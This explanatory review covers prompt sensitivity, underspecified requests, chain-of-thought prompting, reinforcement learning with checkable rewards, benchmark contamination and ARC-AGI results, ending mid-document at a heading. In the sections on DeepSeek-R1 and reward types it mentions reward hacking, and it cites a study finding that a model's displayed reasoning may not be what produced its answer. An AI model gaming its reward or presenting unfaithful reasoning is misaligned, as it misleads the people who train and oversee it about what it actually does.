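Small changes to a prompt can greatly affect a model's performance. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews studies of this effect. In one, accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. In another, the best and worst prompts for the chat version of Llama 2 70B were 45 points apart, and the worst scored 9.38%. In a third, which covered 20 models and 39 tasks, paraphrasing the prompts changed which models ranked highest. According to the review,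 instruction tuning raises average scores but leaves most of this sensitivity.

In *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026), a study of 132,000 prompt variants, the prompts that scored well also gave the most consistent results. They tended to contain specialist terms and explicit instructions. A program that automatically rewrote prompts along these lines reduced the variation in coding performance by up to 40.7%. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026), which covers five models and 120 tasks, reports that changing the grammatical forms of words in prompts produced significant gains in many of the models.

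There is some evidence on the other side. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asks models whether to attend first to a living being or to an object. Across 262 pairs of original and paraphrased questions, it found no statistically reliable change in how often four models put the living being first. The test is narrow because the models had only two options, and the overall rate could stay stable even if individual answers changed in both directions. I would not conclude from it that newer models no longer have the problem.

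### Requests that leave something out

A prompt can be clear and still omit something the task depends on. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes these underspecified requests from ambiguous ones, whose text supports more than one reading. For example, someone might ask for the right dose of a medicine without giving the patient's weight. Nothing in the text shows that a fact is missing, so a model can fill it in with an assumption and answer confidently. In a long conversation, that assumption then affects every later step.

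Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, use "underspecified" more broadly, for any question that has no single interpretation without further context. Their title is an example, since there are many championships. Using a language model, they classified 16% to more than 50% of the questions in several widely used tests as underspecified. Models did significantly worse on these questions, and improved when they filled in the missing details. So some apparent failures at zero-shot tasks are faults in the test, as with Brown and colleagues' "unfairly hard" request for a table of world records.

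Asking a model the same thing several times and comparing its answers can reveal a gap in the instructions, but often misses it. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tests this method on short programming tasks. The models' programs were 2.79 times as inconsistent when the task descriptions were incomplete as when they were complete. But for 50% to 73% of the incomplete tasks, depending on the model and benchmark, all ten attempts produced programs that behaved identically, so comparing them would not have revealed the gap.

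A model could also ask the user for missing information, but agents are not very good at this. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), agents that search the web and write reports most often went ahead without acknowledging that anything was missing. When they did, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. In *LHAW* (2026), agents were allowed to ask questions during long tasks. GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38% of the trials in which it asked any, while Google's Gemini models asked too little in 31%.

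### Writing out the steps

A model can fail at even a complete and well-worded request if it has to answer immediately. In one example, half of a juggler's 16 balls are golf balls, and half of those are blue. GPT-3 answered 8 when asked how many blue golf balls there were. When the prompt ended with "Let's think step by step", GPT-3 first wrote that there were 8 golf balls, then that half of these were blue, and reached the correct answer of 4. Writing down the first result let the model use it in the next step.

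Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, tested this sentence on 12 datasets. For each question, they used one prompt to obtain the reasoning and a second, ending in a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", to obtain the answer. The table gives the percentage of questions that a version of InstructGPT answered correctly in two sets of arithmetic word problems.

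| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| Eight examples with answers | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| Question and "Let's think step by step" | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| Eight examples with written-out reasoning | 93.0 | 48.7 |

Adding one general sentence to the prompt improved accuracy far more than eight ordinary examples did, though less than eight examples with reasoning. It made little difference to simpler arithmetic and lowered the score on one test of common sense. Some of the reported gains also depended on the phrase the researchers used to ask for the answer. On a puzzle about whether a coin is still heads up after several people may have flipped it, accuracy rose from 12.8% to 91.4%. But guessing would give about 50%, and with a different answer phrase, accuracy without the added sentence was 53.8%. The MultiArith result barely changed with the phrase.

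Kojima and colleagues suggest that simple prompts may bring out other broad abilities that researchers have overlooked. Their result also means that a low score on a zero-shot test may only show that nobody has found the right prompt yet.

### Rewards that a program can check

Developers later trained models to write out their reasoning without a special prompt. The main method is reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, where a program, rather than a human or reward model, checks the answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how this method became central to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5.

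The company DeepSeek explained its version in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each problem, the model writes a group of 16 answers, each with its reasoning. A program compares the final answer with the known solution, or runs the model's code on a set of tests, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. (A second reward, for using the right format, works in the same way.) Each answer i then receives a score relative to its group:

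Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If all 16 are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem.

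DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without first showing it any examples of human reasoning. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches, although the reward depended only on the answer and the format.

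This first model, R1-Zero, sometimes mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and was weak at writing and open-ended questions. For the main R1 model, DeepSeek added thousands of readable examples and further training with reward models for general requests. It avoided reward models for mathematics and code because a model in training can learn to get high scores from them without giving better answers, which is called reward hacking.

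Rewarding a model for correct answers does not ensure that the reasoning it shows users is a reliable account of how it reached them. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tests whether a model's answer depends on its reasoning by cutting the reasoning short at various points and measuring how much the answer changes. It also checks whether a second model can work out the answer from the reasoning. Rewarding correct answers alone did not ensure that the answer depended on the reasoning or could be worked out from it.

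### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training gives a model new abilities or makes its existing ones more reliable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for the second view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.92). Pass@1 therefore measures how reliably a model solves problems, while pass@k with a large k also counts problems that it can solve only occasionally.

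The models trained by reinforcement learning did better than their base models when each had one attempt at a problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 percentage points ahead after 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because when the researchers read the base model's answers to 25 very hard problems that it had solved, they found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24. They concluded that the training makes good solutions more likely but narrows the range of problems a model can solve.

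Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the places in a text where RL training makes a difference. They had a base model with 4 billion weights solve 120 AIME problems, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, raised accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, nearly matching the trained model's 19.3%. Just making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, raised accuracy to 13.2%. A few changes can have a large effect because a single token can redirect everything after it, but the base model could evidently write most of a correct solution once steered in the right direction.

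A more controlled experiment helps explain this steering. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught versions of a small model to solve artificial arithmetic puzzles by working forward from the start, backward from the result, or in either direction at random. Each method suited one of two kinds of puzzle. After reinforcement learning on harder puzzles, models taught both methods learned which one to use and reached at least 95% accuracy, while those taught only one levelled off at about 50% to 60%. This training also made the models better at the methods they already had, but the researchers never saw a new method appear.

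Other researchers have found gains that look more like new abilities. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), models practised combining three or four numbers to reach a target. The smaller model then solved nearly 70% of puzzles with five numbers and about 40% of those with six, given 32 attempts at each. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) concludes that reinforcement learning can produce new strategies, but only in a model that has already learned the component skills. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes the usual limit to the problem of the 16 wrong answers. A model gets no signal from the problems it most needs to learn from unless something else, such as a well-chosen sequence of easier problems, first helps it solve one.

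These results conflict less than they seem to. Both sides find that the training depends heavily on what the base model can already do, and they disagree partly about whether a new combination of old skills counts as a new ability. Most of the experiments used small models and much less training than leading laboratories can afford, so they don't show what happens at a larger scale. The acceleration claim doesn't depend much on whether training creates new abilities. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts is of little use when nobody can pick out the correct attempt, so making it succeed most of the time is a large practical advance even if the ability isn't new.

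### Tasks without an automatic checker

Most everyday requests, such as asking for advice or a cover letter, have no answer that a program can check. *SARL* (2026) describes this as a bottleneck and proposes rewarding the structure of a model's reasoning, which requires no answer key. It is hard to tell from ordinary models whether skills learned on mathematics carry over to such requests, because developers usually change both the training prompts and the type of reward.

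Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, varied the two separately. They trained copies of a 4-billion-weight base model on 5,000 prompts each, and rewarded them using either an automatic checker or a reward model that predicts human preferences. The first two tests below measure accuracy in mathematics and programming. The last two measure how often another language model judged the trained model's replies in open-ended conversation better than a competitor's. All figures are percentages.

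| Training prompts | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Conversation | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Half of each | Reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |

Training on mathematics with a checker also improved programming considerably, even though the prompts contained almost no code. It improved conversation too, but a similar model trained with a checker on 46 times as many questions, from many subjects, did no better in conversation. Surprisingly, a model trained only on conversation, without ever seeing a correct answer, nearly matched the mathematics-trained model on most tests of mathematics and code. It fell behind mainly on the hardest competition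 problems, scoring 11.7% against 14.3% on AIME.

Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may contain some information about correctness. If so, reward models could extend this training to tasks without a checker, but they also bring back the risk of reward hacking. Yin and colleagues' training runs lasted only 60 rounds. DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage, because it had found that longer training with them could lead to reward hacking.

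## How much zero-shot success depends on similar tasks in the training data

It is very hard to show that a model pretrained on much of the web has had no training for a task. Most developers don't publish their training data. Even when they do, a search can find examples of a task but can rarely rule them out, because the task may appear in another format or in other words.

Take an exercise from MBPP, a collection of short Python problems. It asks for a function that flattens a nested list, turning [1, [2, 3]] into [1, 2, 3]. A model's training data could have prepared it for this exercise in four ways:

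- It could contain an exact copy of the exercise and its solution.
- It could contain a reworded equivalent, such as code from someone's project that does the same job under another name.
- It could contain practice on the same kind of task, such as thousands of other short Python exercises, none of them about nested lists.
- It could mention the same concepts often, in web pages that discuss nested lists without setting any exercise.

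Contamination is the presence of exact copies or close equivalents of test items in the training data. Practice and familiarity with similar tasks also affect how much we can infer about a model's other abilities from a good score, though they are not faults in themselves.

### Evidence from older models

Because of the lack of published training data, Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, compared models' results on datasets released before and after each model's training data cut-off. They tested 12 models, including five from OpenAI's GPT-3 series, on 16 classification datasets. The models did better than always giving the most common label significantly more often on the older datasets. On tasks with no sign of contamination, they rarely beat this baseline by a statistically significant margin, with or without examples in the prompt.

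Models fine-tuned on each dataset did about as well on the new ones as on the old, which suggests the newer datasets weren't simply harder. One update to GPT-3 raised its scores on datasets from before 2021 and lowered them on later ones, which is hard to explain as a general improvement. But a dataset's date is only indirect evidence of whether a model saw the task in training, and all these models are far weaker than current ones. The study suggests that much early zero-shot success depended on exposure to the task, but we can't tell from it whether that is still true.

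Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, looked at familiarity with concepts. They counted how often 4,029 concepts, such as "goldfish", appeared in the training data of 34 models that connect images and text. For models of the CLIP type, accuracy on a concept rose in a straight line with the logarithm of its frequency:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of training examples)

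Suppose that a model recognizes a concept 40% of the time after 1,000 examples, and that each tenfold increase in examples adds 10 percentage points. It would need 10,000 examples to reach 50% and a million to reach 70%. Steady gains therefore require exponentially more data. The relationship held even after the researchers removed the 50 million training images most similar to the tests, so near-copies do not explain it. They concluded that much of these models' "zero-shot" success comes from the test concepts appearing often in their training data. This is good evidence about recognizing objects in pictures, but weaker evidence about language models, which often have to combine familiar concepts in new ways.

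Developers can also prepare a model for a kind of test without using any of its questions, for example by training it on other multiple-choice exams. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, do not regard this as malpractice, but they show that it distorts comparisons between models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, newer models seemed to score higher than older ones for the same amount of pretraining computation. When the researchers gave every model the same practice before the test, old and new models followed the same trend. Most of the apparently sudden jumps in ability also disappeared, including some that the researchers could not explain by the choice of metric.

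### Reworded test questions in Olmo 3's training data

More recent studies search training data directly or deliberately add test material to it. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, did both with Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data. They searched 1% of the pretraining data and all of the data from later training stages, about 260 gigabytes of text. They looked for reworded equivalents, which they define as training items that teach a model enough to solve a test question and which can be more general problems with the same solution.

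The researchers used an embedding model because a search for shared wording would miss these equivalents. The model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each test question, they took up to 100 of the closest texts from each of five datasets and had a language model judge whether each was equivalent to the question. They found at least one equivalent for 76% of the questions from CodeForces, a collection of competitive programming problems, and for every question in MBPP.

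Standard filters mostly delete texts that share a run of words or characters with a test question, so they would have left nearly all of these equivalents in place. The researchers reproduced the published filters for GPT-3, GPT-4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Olmo 3 itself, and several other common methods. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the equivalents, and all of them together removed 10.9% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP. Developers can compare meanings when a dataset is small. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) checked 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items by both wording and meaning. Doing the same for trillions of tokens of pretraining data would take far more computation.

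The CodeForces figure is less certain than the one for MBPP. A question counts as contaminated if even one of its candidate texts is an equivalent, so even a low rate of false matches by the judge can inflate the figure. In a sample the researchers labelled by hand, the judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the non-equivalents. At that rate, 100 unrelated texts would produce at least one false match more than 99% of the time (1 − 0.945¹⁰⁰). The researchers had a stronger model recheck the matches, which should have removed many of these errors, and the first judge also missed some real equivalents. For MBPP, about 40% of the closest texts were equivalents, far more than the judge's false matches could explain.

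Spiesberger and colleagues examined whether training on equivalent questions affects scores. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in each of three tests, with worked reasoning by Claude Opus 4.5, then gave it the original questions from both halves and a related test. The table shows percentages of correct answers. "Reworded" means the most heavily altered stories for MuSR and simple paraphrases for ZebraLogic.

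| Test | Duplicates | Before | After: practised half | After: other half | Related test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | Exact | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3 → 27.7 |
| MuSR | Reworded | 66.0 | 87.5 | 87.9 | 28.3 → 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | Exact | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1 → 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Reworded | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1 → 49.3 |
| MBPP (Python exercises) | Exact | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3 → 49.2 |
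| MBPP | Reworded | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3 → 67.0 |

Olmo 3 improved by more than 20 points on both halves of MuSR but hardly changed on a related detective test. The researchers call this shallow generalization because the gains extend to new questions from the same test but not to related tests. Similar subject matter was not enough to produce these gains, since the model's score barely moved when they trained it on the texts that were closest to the MuSR questions without being equivalent to them.

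The other two tests fit the pattern less well. Training on reworded ZebraLogic puzzles helped little, and one heavily altered version lowered the score by more than 8 points. ZebraLogic is also a poor test of unseen questions here, because Olmo 3's original training data contained exact copies of about half of it, an error that the model's developers have since fixed. Training on reworded MBPP exercises also raised the score on HumanEval, another programming test, by almost 12 points, which looks more like a broader improvement in programming than a gain limited to MBPP.

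The researchers next tried to estimate the effect of a realistic amount of exposure. If 40% of the 0.1% of training texts closest to a given MBPP question are equivalent to it, then about 4 in every 10,000 training texts are equivalent to it (0.4 × 0.001 = 0.0004). To apply this rate to MuSR, they replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with four reworded versions of each of 125 MuSR questions. Three models trained on this mixture scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 questions than models trained only on the ordinary examples.

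This amount is probably unrealistic for MuSR. The rate comes from MBPP, which contains many common exercises, while the search of Olmo 3's data found no MuSR equivalents. Because the researchers duplicated 125 questions at once, murder mysteries also made up 5% of the training examples. For Olmo 3, more than half of the gap arose because the model trained on ordinary examples got worse in the second half of training.

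The evidence that the gains don't transfer is weaker still. Olmo 3 scored 28% on the related detective test, where guessing gives about 24%, so the test might not have shown an improvement. The related test for ZebraLogic consists of science questions rather than logic puzzles. All the models had between 7 and 9 billion weights, and much larger ones might generalize differently. The experiments provide good evidence that reworded questions can raise scores substantially, but less convincing evidence that the gains usually fail to transfer.

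### Other estimates of the effect

Other experiments from 2026 give different estimates, largely because they measure different things. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) made up 2,048 programming tasks in which a model has to choose between four values and can know the right one only by having seen the answer in training. Singh trained two copies of each model, each on the answers to a different half of the tasks. Seeing the answers in training raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points from about 25%, the score expected from guessing.

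These gains persisted, though some shrank, when Singh reworded the tasks or renamed the data fields. This is not very surprising, since every version kept the same identifying key, which the training had linked to the answer. The design cleanly measures how much a model recalls, but Singh notes that it does not measure the effect of contamination that occurs naturally on the web.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, pretrained small models on data containing 0 to 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of competition problems. Up to 10 copies made little difference to the number of correct answers, while about 100 copies brought the models close to a perfect score. The gains disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers. The models had memorized solutions without learning any mathematics they could apply to other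 problems.

This is almost the opposite of the MuSR result, where exact copies helped just as much on questions the model had not practised. Model size may be part of the reason, since the largest model in the MATH experiment had 344 million weights, about a twentieth as many as Olmo 3. The MATH copies were also added during pretraining, whereas the MuSR copies were added later, during fine-tuning, and included detailed reasoning. Correcting a score for contamination requires knowing something about the particular model and test, so there is no standard number of points to subtract.

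### Correcting a reported score

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and 30 of the questions were in its training data. It gets 29 of those 30 right, and 51 of the other 70. The simplest correction is to drop the leaked questions, which gives 51/70, or 73%. This is reasonable if the leaked questions are about as hard as the rest. If hard questions were more likely to leak, the remaining 70 are easier than the full test and 73% is too high.

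Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, allow for this by estimating how the model would have done on each leaked question without having seen it:

corrected score = (1/n) × Σ [pᵢ × cᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) × yᵢ]

Here n is the number of questions, and yᵢ is 1 if the model answered question i correctly and 0 if it didn't. The probability that the question leaked is pᵢ, and cᵢ is the probability that the model would have answered it correctly without a leak. To estimate cᵢ, we could use a similar model that has not seen the questions. If that model gets 40% of the 30 leaked questions right, they count as 12 correct answers. Adding the 51 correct answers on the other 70 questions gives a corrected score of (12 + 51)/100, or 63%. The formula also covers questions that may or may not have leaked. If pᵢ is 0.5 and cᵢ is 0.4, a correct answer counts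 as 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7.

To estimate pᵢ, the researchers propose that developers add some test questions to the training data and record which ones. Developers can then compare the model's responses to questions it has and hasn't seen. Ten examples are enough for simple methods. Outsiders can't make this comparison without the developer's help. It works much better for questions that appear dozens of times in the training data than for those that appear once, where it is only slightly better than guessing.

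The method counts any improvement on the other questions as real learning, so it would not remove shallow generalization. If practice on reworded questions had added 10 points on the 70 clean questions, as it did on MuSR, the model would have answered only about 44 of them correctly without that practice. The score without any exposure would then be closer to 56% than the reported 80%.

### Gemini 3 and the ARC colour code

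Keeping a test private prevents leaks but does not stop developers from training on similar tasks. The first two ARC-AGI tests, which Chollet designed to measure how well a system handles new problems, consist of puzzles with coloured grids. The test-taker sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Official scores come from private puzzles. Language models receive the grids as numbers, each standing for one of ten colours.

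The ARC Prize Foundation gave ARC puzzles to Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think with a prompt that mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor any colours. The model's reasoning still called 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches the colour code used in ARC. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presents this as a strong sign that Gemini 3's training data included plenty of ARC material. The foundation believes that leading models have been trained heavily on this type of puzzle, whether by accident or by design. A developer could have a model invent and solve puzzles, check the solutions with a program, train the model on the correct ones, and repeat the process millions of times. Most of the private puzzles would then resemble something in the training data.

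The colour code is good evidence that Gemini 3 was exposed to ARC, but weak evidence of this kind of practice. Gemini 3 could have learned the code from public web pages that discuss the puzzles, and knowing that 3 stands for green doesn't reveal a puzzle's rule. The foundation now recommends that private test puzzles differ in kind from any public examples (see the next section).

### Rare programming languages

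Researchers can also look for tasks that developers have little reason to train for. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) uses five programming languages that are strange by design and have almost no commercial use. One of them, Brainfuck, has only eight commands, and programs in another, Shakespeare, read like plays. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, about 685,000 projects are tagged Python, compared with 2,028 for Brainfuck and 11 for Shakespeare.

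Five models received the same 80 problems in each programming language, together with the language's documentation. The best models solved every problem in Python. In the rare languages, the highest score was 11.2%, which GPT-5.4 reached in Befunge-98 when it could see the results of running its code and try again. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised scores by an average of only 0.8 points.

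Rarity cannot fully explain this gap. Whitespace, a language written entirely in spaces, tabs and line breaks, has more GitHub projects than Befunge-98 (125 against 86), yet no model solved any problems in it. The languages are also awkward to write in, and a person who had read the documentation only once and couldn't test their program would probably struggle too.

Models did far better with the tools a programmer would use. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested six models that could write files, run their programs any number of times, and submit up to three answers per problem. Across four of the five languages, GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%. In Brainfuck, GPT-5.4 solved 2.5% with a plain prompt and 98.8% with the tools.

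GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 often wrote Python programs to generate code in the unfamiliar languages, Brainfuck and Befunge-98, instead of writing it directly, although the prompt did not suggest this. When the researchers banned this method, GPT-5.4 solved only 29 of the 80 Brainfuck problems and Opus 4.6 solved 27. Advice about the method did not help the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6, which still solved 12, but a small library of helper code raised its score to 64. Haiku 4.5, the smallest Claude model, solved just 7 even with the library.

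The agents' success still depended on training data, because they relied on Python, which they could already use extremely well. But they had to discover that Python could help, and turning an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one is a large part of how people deal with new tasks. The results also suggest that performance on familiar work may be a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar work. The six models scored within 7 points of one another on SWE-Bench Verified, which uses real problems from popular Python projects, but were 88 points apart in the rare languages.

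### When practice matters

A common reply to findings about contamination is that people also practise. Law students work through past papers before an exam, and nobody concludes that they know no law. Spiesberger and colleagues consider a related objection, that developers may not need models that can handle unfamiliar tasks if they can include every common task in the training data. They accept that models trained this way could be very useful, but doubt that filling in the gaps between familiar tasks, however well, is equivalent to handling unfamiliar ones.

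Whether training on similar tasks matters depends on what we want to infer. If we want to know whether a model can translate contracts, training on millions of translations doesn't matter, as long as the test uses new contracts. Such training also weakens the acceleration claim very little, because a laboratory can use an ability no matter how the model acquired it.

Practice is a bigger problem when we use a test as evidence of abilities it doesn't measure. A good result in a law exam suggests that a graduate can also handle unfamiliar cases, partly because students can't prepare for every possible question and so have to understand the subject. A model can train on far more questions than any student, and may do well without that understanding. This gives some support to Perez-Cruz and Shin's doubts about inferring a model's general ability from its exam results.

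Practice can also improve general ability, as reworded MBPP exercises seem to have done for programming. Researchers can check for this by adding a related test that the model has not practised for. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend a test on which the model already scores well above chance, though their own detective test did not meet this condition. Even a clear improvement on the related test would not show that the model learns efficiently.

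## How models perform in unfamiliar environments and on unsolved problems

A model cannot recall an answer that nobody had found before its training ended. Researchers can therefore test more than recall by inventing tasks and keeping them private, as the ARC Prize Foundation does for its ARC-AGI tests, or by using unsolved problems, of which mathematics has thousands. Models improved greatly on both kinds of test in 2026.

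### Intelligence as efficient learning

The ARC-AGI tests are based on Chollet's definition of general intelligence as the ability to learn from little experience, which he called skill-acquisition efficiency in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). By this standard, a program that needs millions of practice games to master Go is very skilful but not very intelligent. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, similarly defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently.

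Each of the coloured-grid puzzles in the first test, ARC-AGI-1, has its own rule and only a few examples, so a system can't learn the rule through ordinary training. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average, but language models did badly for years. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations.

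The Foundation's explanation is that base models can only retrieve and blend patterns from their training data, which is little use when the rule is new. It notes that the latest base models still did poorly in March 2026. Part of the difficulty may simply be that a base model normally has to produce the answer straight away, whereas a person guesses a rule, tries it on the examples and thinks again if it fails. Reasoning models can do this in writing, and OpenAI's o1 and o3 were the first language models to make real progress on the puzzles. The best system in the 2024 contest scored 53.5% with a different approach, test-time training, which briefly adjusts a model's weights for each puzzle.

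ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that combine several rules and take people about five minutes each. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025) that o3 scored 3%. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the winner of the 2025 contest scored 24% at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. The Foundation suspects that practice on similar puzzles accounts for some of this performance, so these scores are weaker evidence of efficient learning than they look.

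### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. The Foundation has published 25 of them. It keeps 55 "semi-private" games for testing companies' models and another 55 for its contest. A model receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, chooses an action, and then receives the result. It can press one of five keys, press undo or click any cell, though not every game uses all of these actions.

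The ARC-AGI-3 prompt tells the model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but not what the keys do or what counts as winning. A zero-shot prompt normally describes the task, so in this respect ARC-AGI-3 is harder than a zero-shot test, although the model can learn from the results of its own moves. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a public game whose rules players have to discover for themselves. The player carries a symbol and has to make it match a target before running out of energy. Touching certain markers rotates the symbol or changes its colour, and refuelling stations restore energy but work only once.

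Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers avoided letters, numbers, and conventions such as green for "go", and tried not to imitate existing games. A player needs only a basic understanding of objects, shapes, simple physics, and characters that pursue goals.

The Foundation tested candidate games on 486 members of the public, with ten people trying each one. It kept only games that at least two of the ten finished on their first attempt. The Foundation uses this standard when it states that humans can solve 100% of the games, so a typical person may not be able to finish them all.

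### How the scoring works

The score measures how many actions a model needs compared with people. For each level, the human baseline h is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If the model takes a actions, its score for level l is

Sₗ = min(1.15, h/a)²

Squaring increases the penalty for wasted actions, so a model that takes ten times as many actions as the baseline gets 1% for the level instead of 10%. The limit of 1.15 prevents a lucky shortcut on one level from dominating the result. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for any length of time between them without lowering its score.

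A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, so that level 5 counts five times as much as level 1:

game score = Σ (l × Sₗ) / Σ l

Unsolved levels score zero but still count in the denominator, and a game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The final result is the average of all game scores.

Suppose a model solves the first four of six levels and takes twice as many actions as the human baseline on each. Each solved level scores (1/2)² = 0.25. The weights of the solved levels add up to 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10, and the weights of all six levels add up to 21, so the game score is 10 × 0.25 / 21, or about 12%. If the model had matched the human baseline on those four levels, it would have scored 10/21, or about 48%.

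A score of 100% is well above the average person's, because many testers did not finish every level, and half of those who completed a level took at least the median number of actions. OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

To limit costs, the Foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. The Foundation considers the effect on scores negligible, because such a slow solution would earn at most 4% for that level. However, a stopped model also can't attempt later levels, so the rule could slightly understate the ability of a model that starts slowly.

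### Scores in 2026

At release in March, the best score was 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* looks at what two models from the spring did wrong, based on 160 recordings of public games. Three mistakes were common:

- **Not connecting observations.** In a painting game, Claude Opus 4.7 learned within six moves that one key turned a bucket and another poured paint, but it never worked out that it should turn the bucket and then pour.
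- **Mistaking the game for a familiar one.** GPT-5.5 treated the game with the carried symbol as Breakout, an old arcade game about knocking out bricks with a ball.
- **Winning for the wrong reason.** Opus 4.7 completed the first level of another game while believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, and it never recovered from the false theory.

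The second mistake is especially relevant to zero-shot ability because it shows that pretraining can hurt performance. A model trained on text about thousands of games can draw on many theories that are wrong for a new one.

Scores then rose quickly. The table gives ARC Prize's results for two kinds of harness, the software that connects a model to a test. The standard harness is nearly the same for every model. A provider adapter uses memory features that the model's developer built for general use.

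| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (probably) |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

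The standard scores for the last three models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Zvi Mowshowitz gives a slightly lower standard score of 79% for Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). ARC Prize lists 97.7% for Fable 5.2 without naming the harness, but the scores it lists for Astra and Argon are adapter scores.

### Why the harness matters so much

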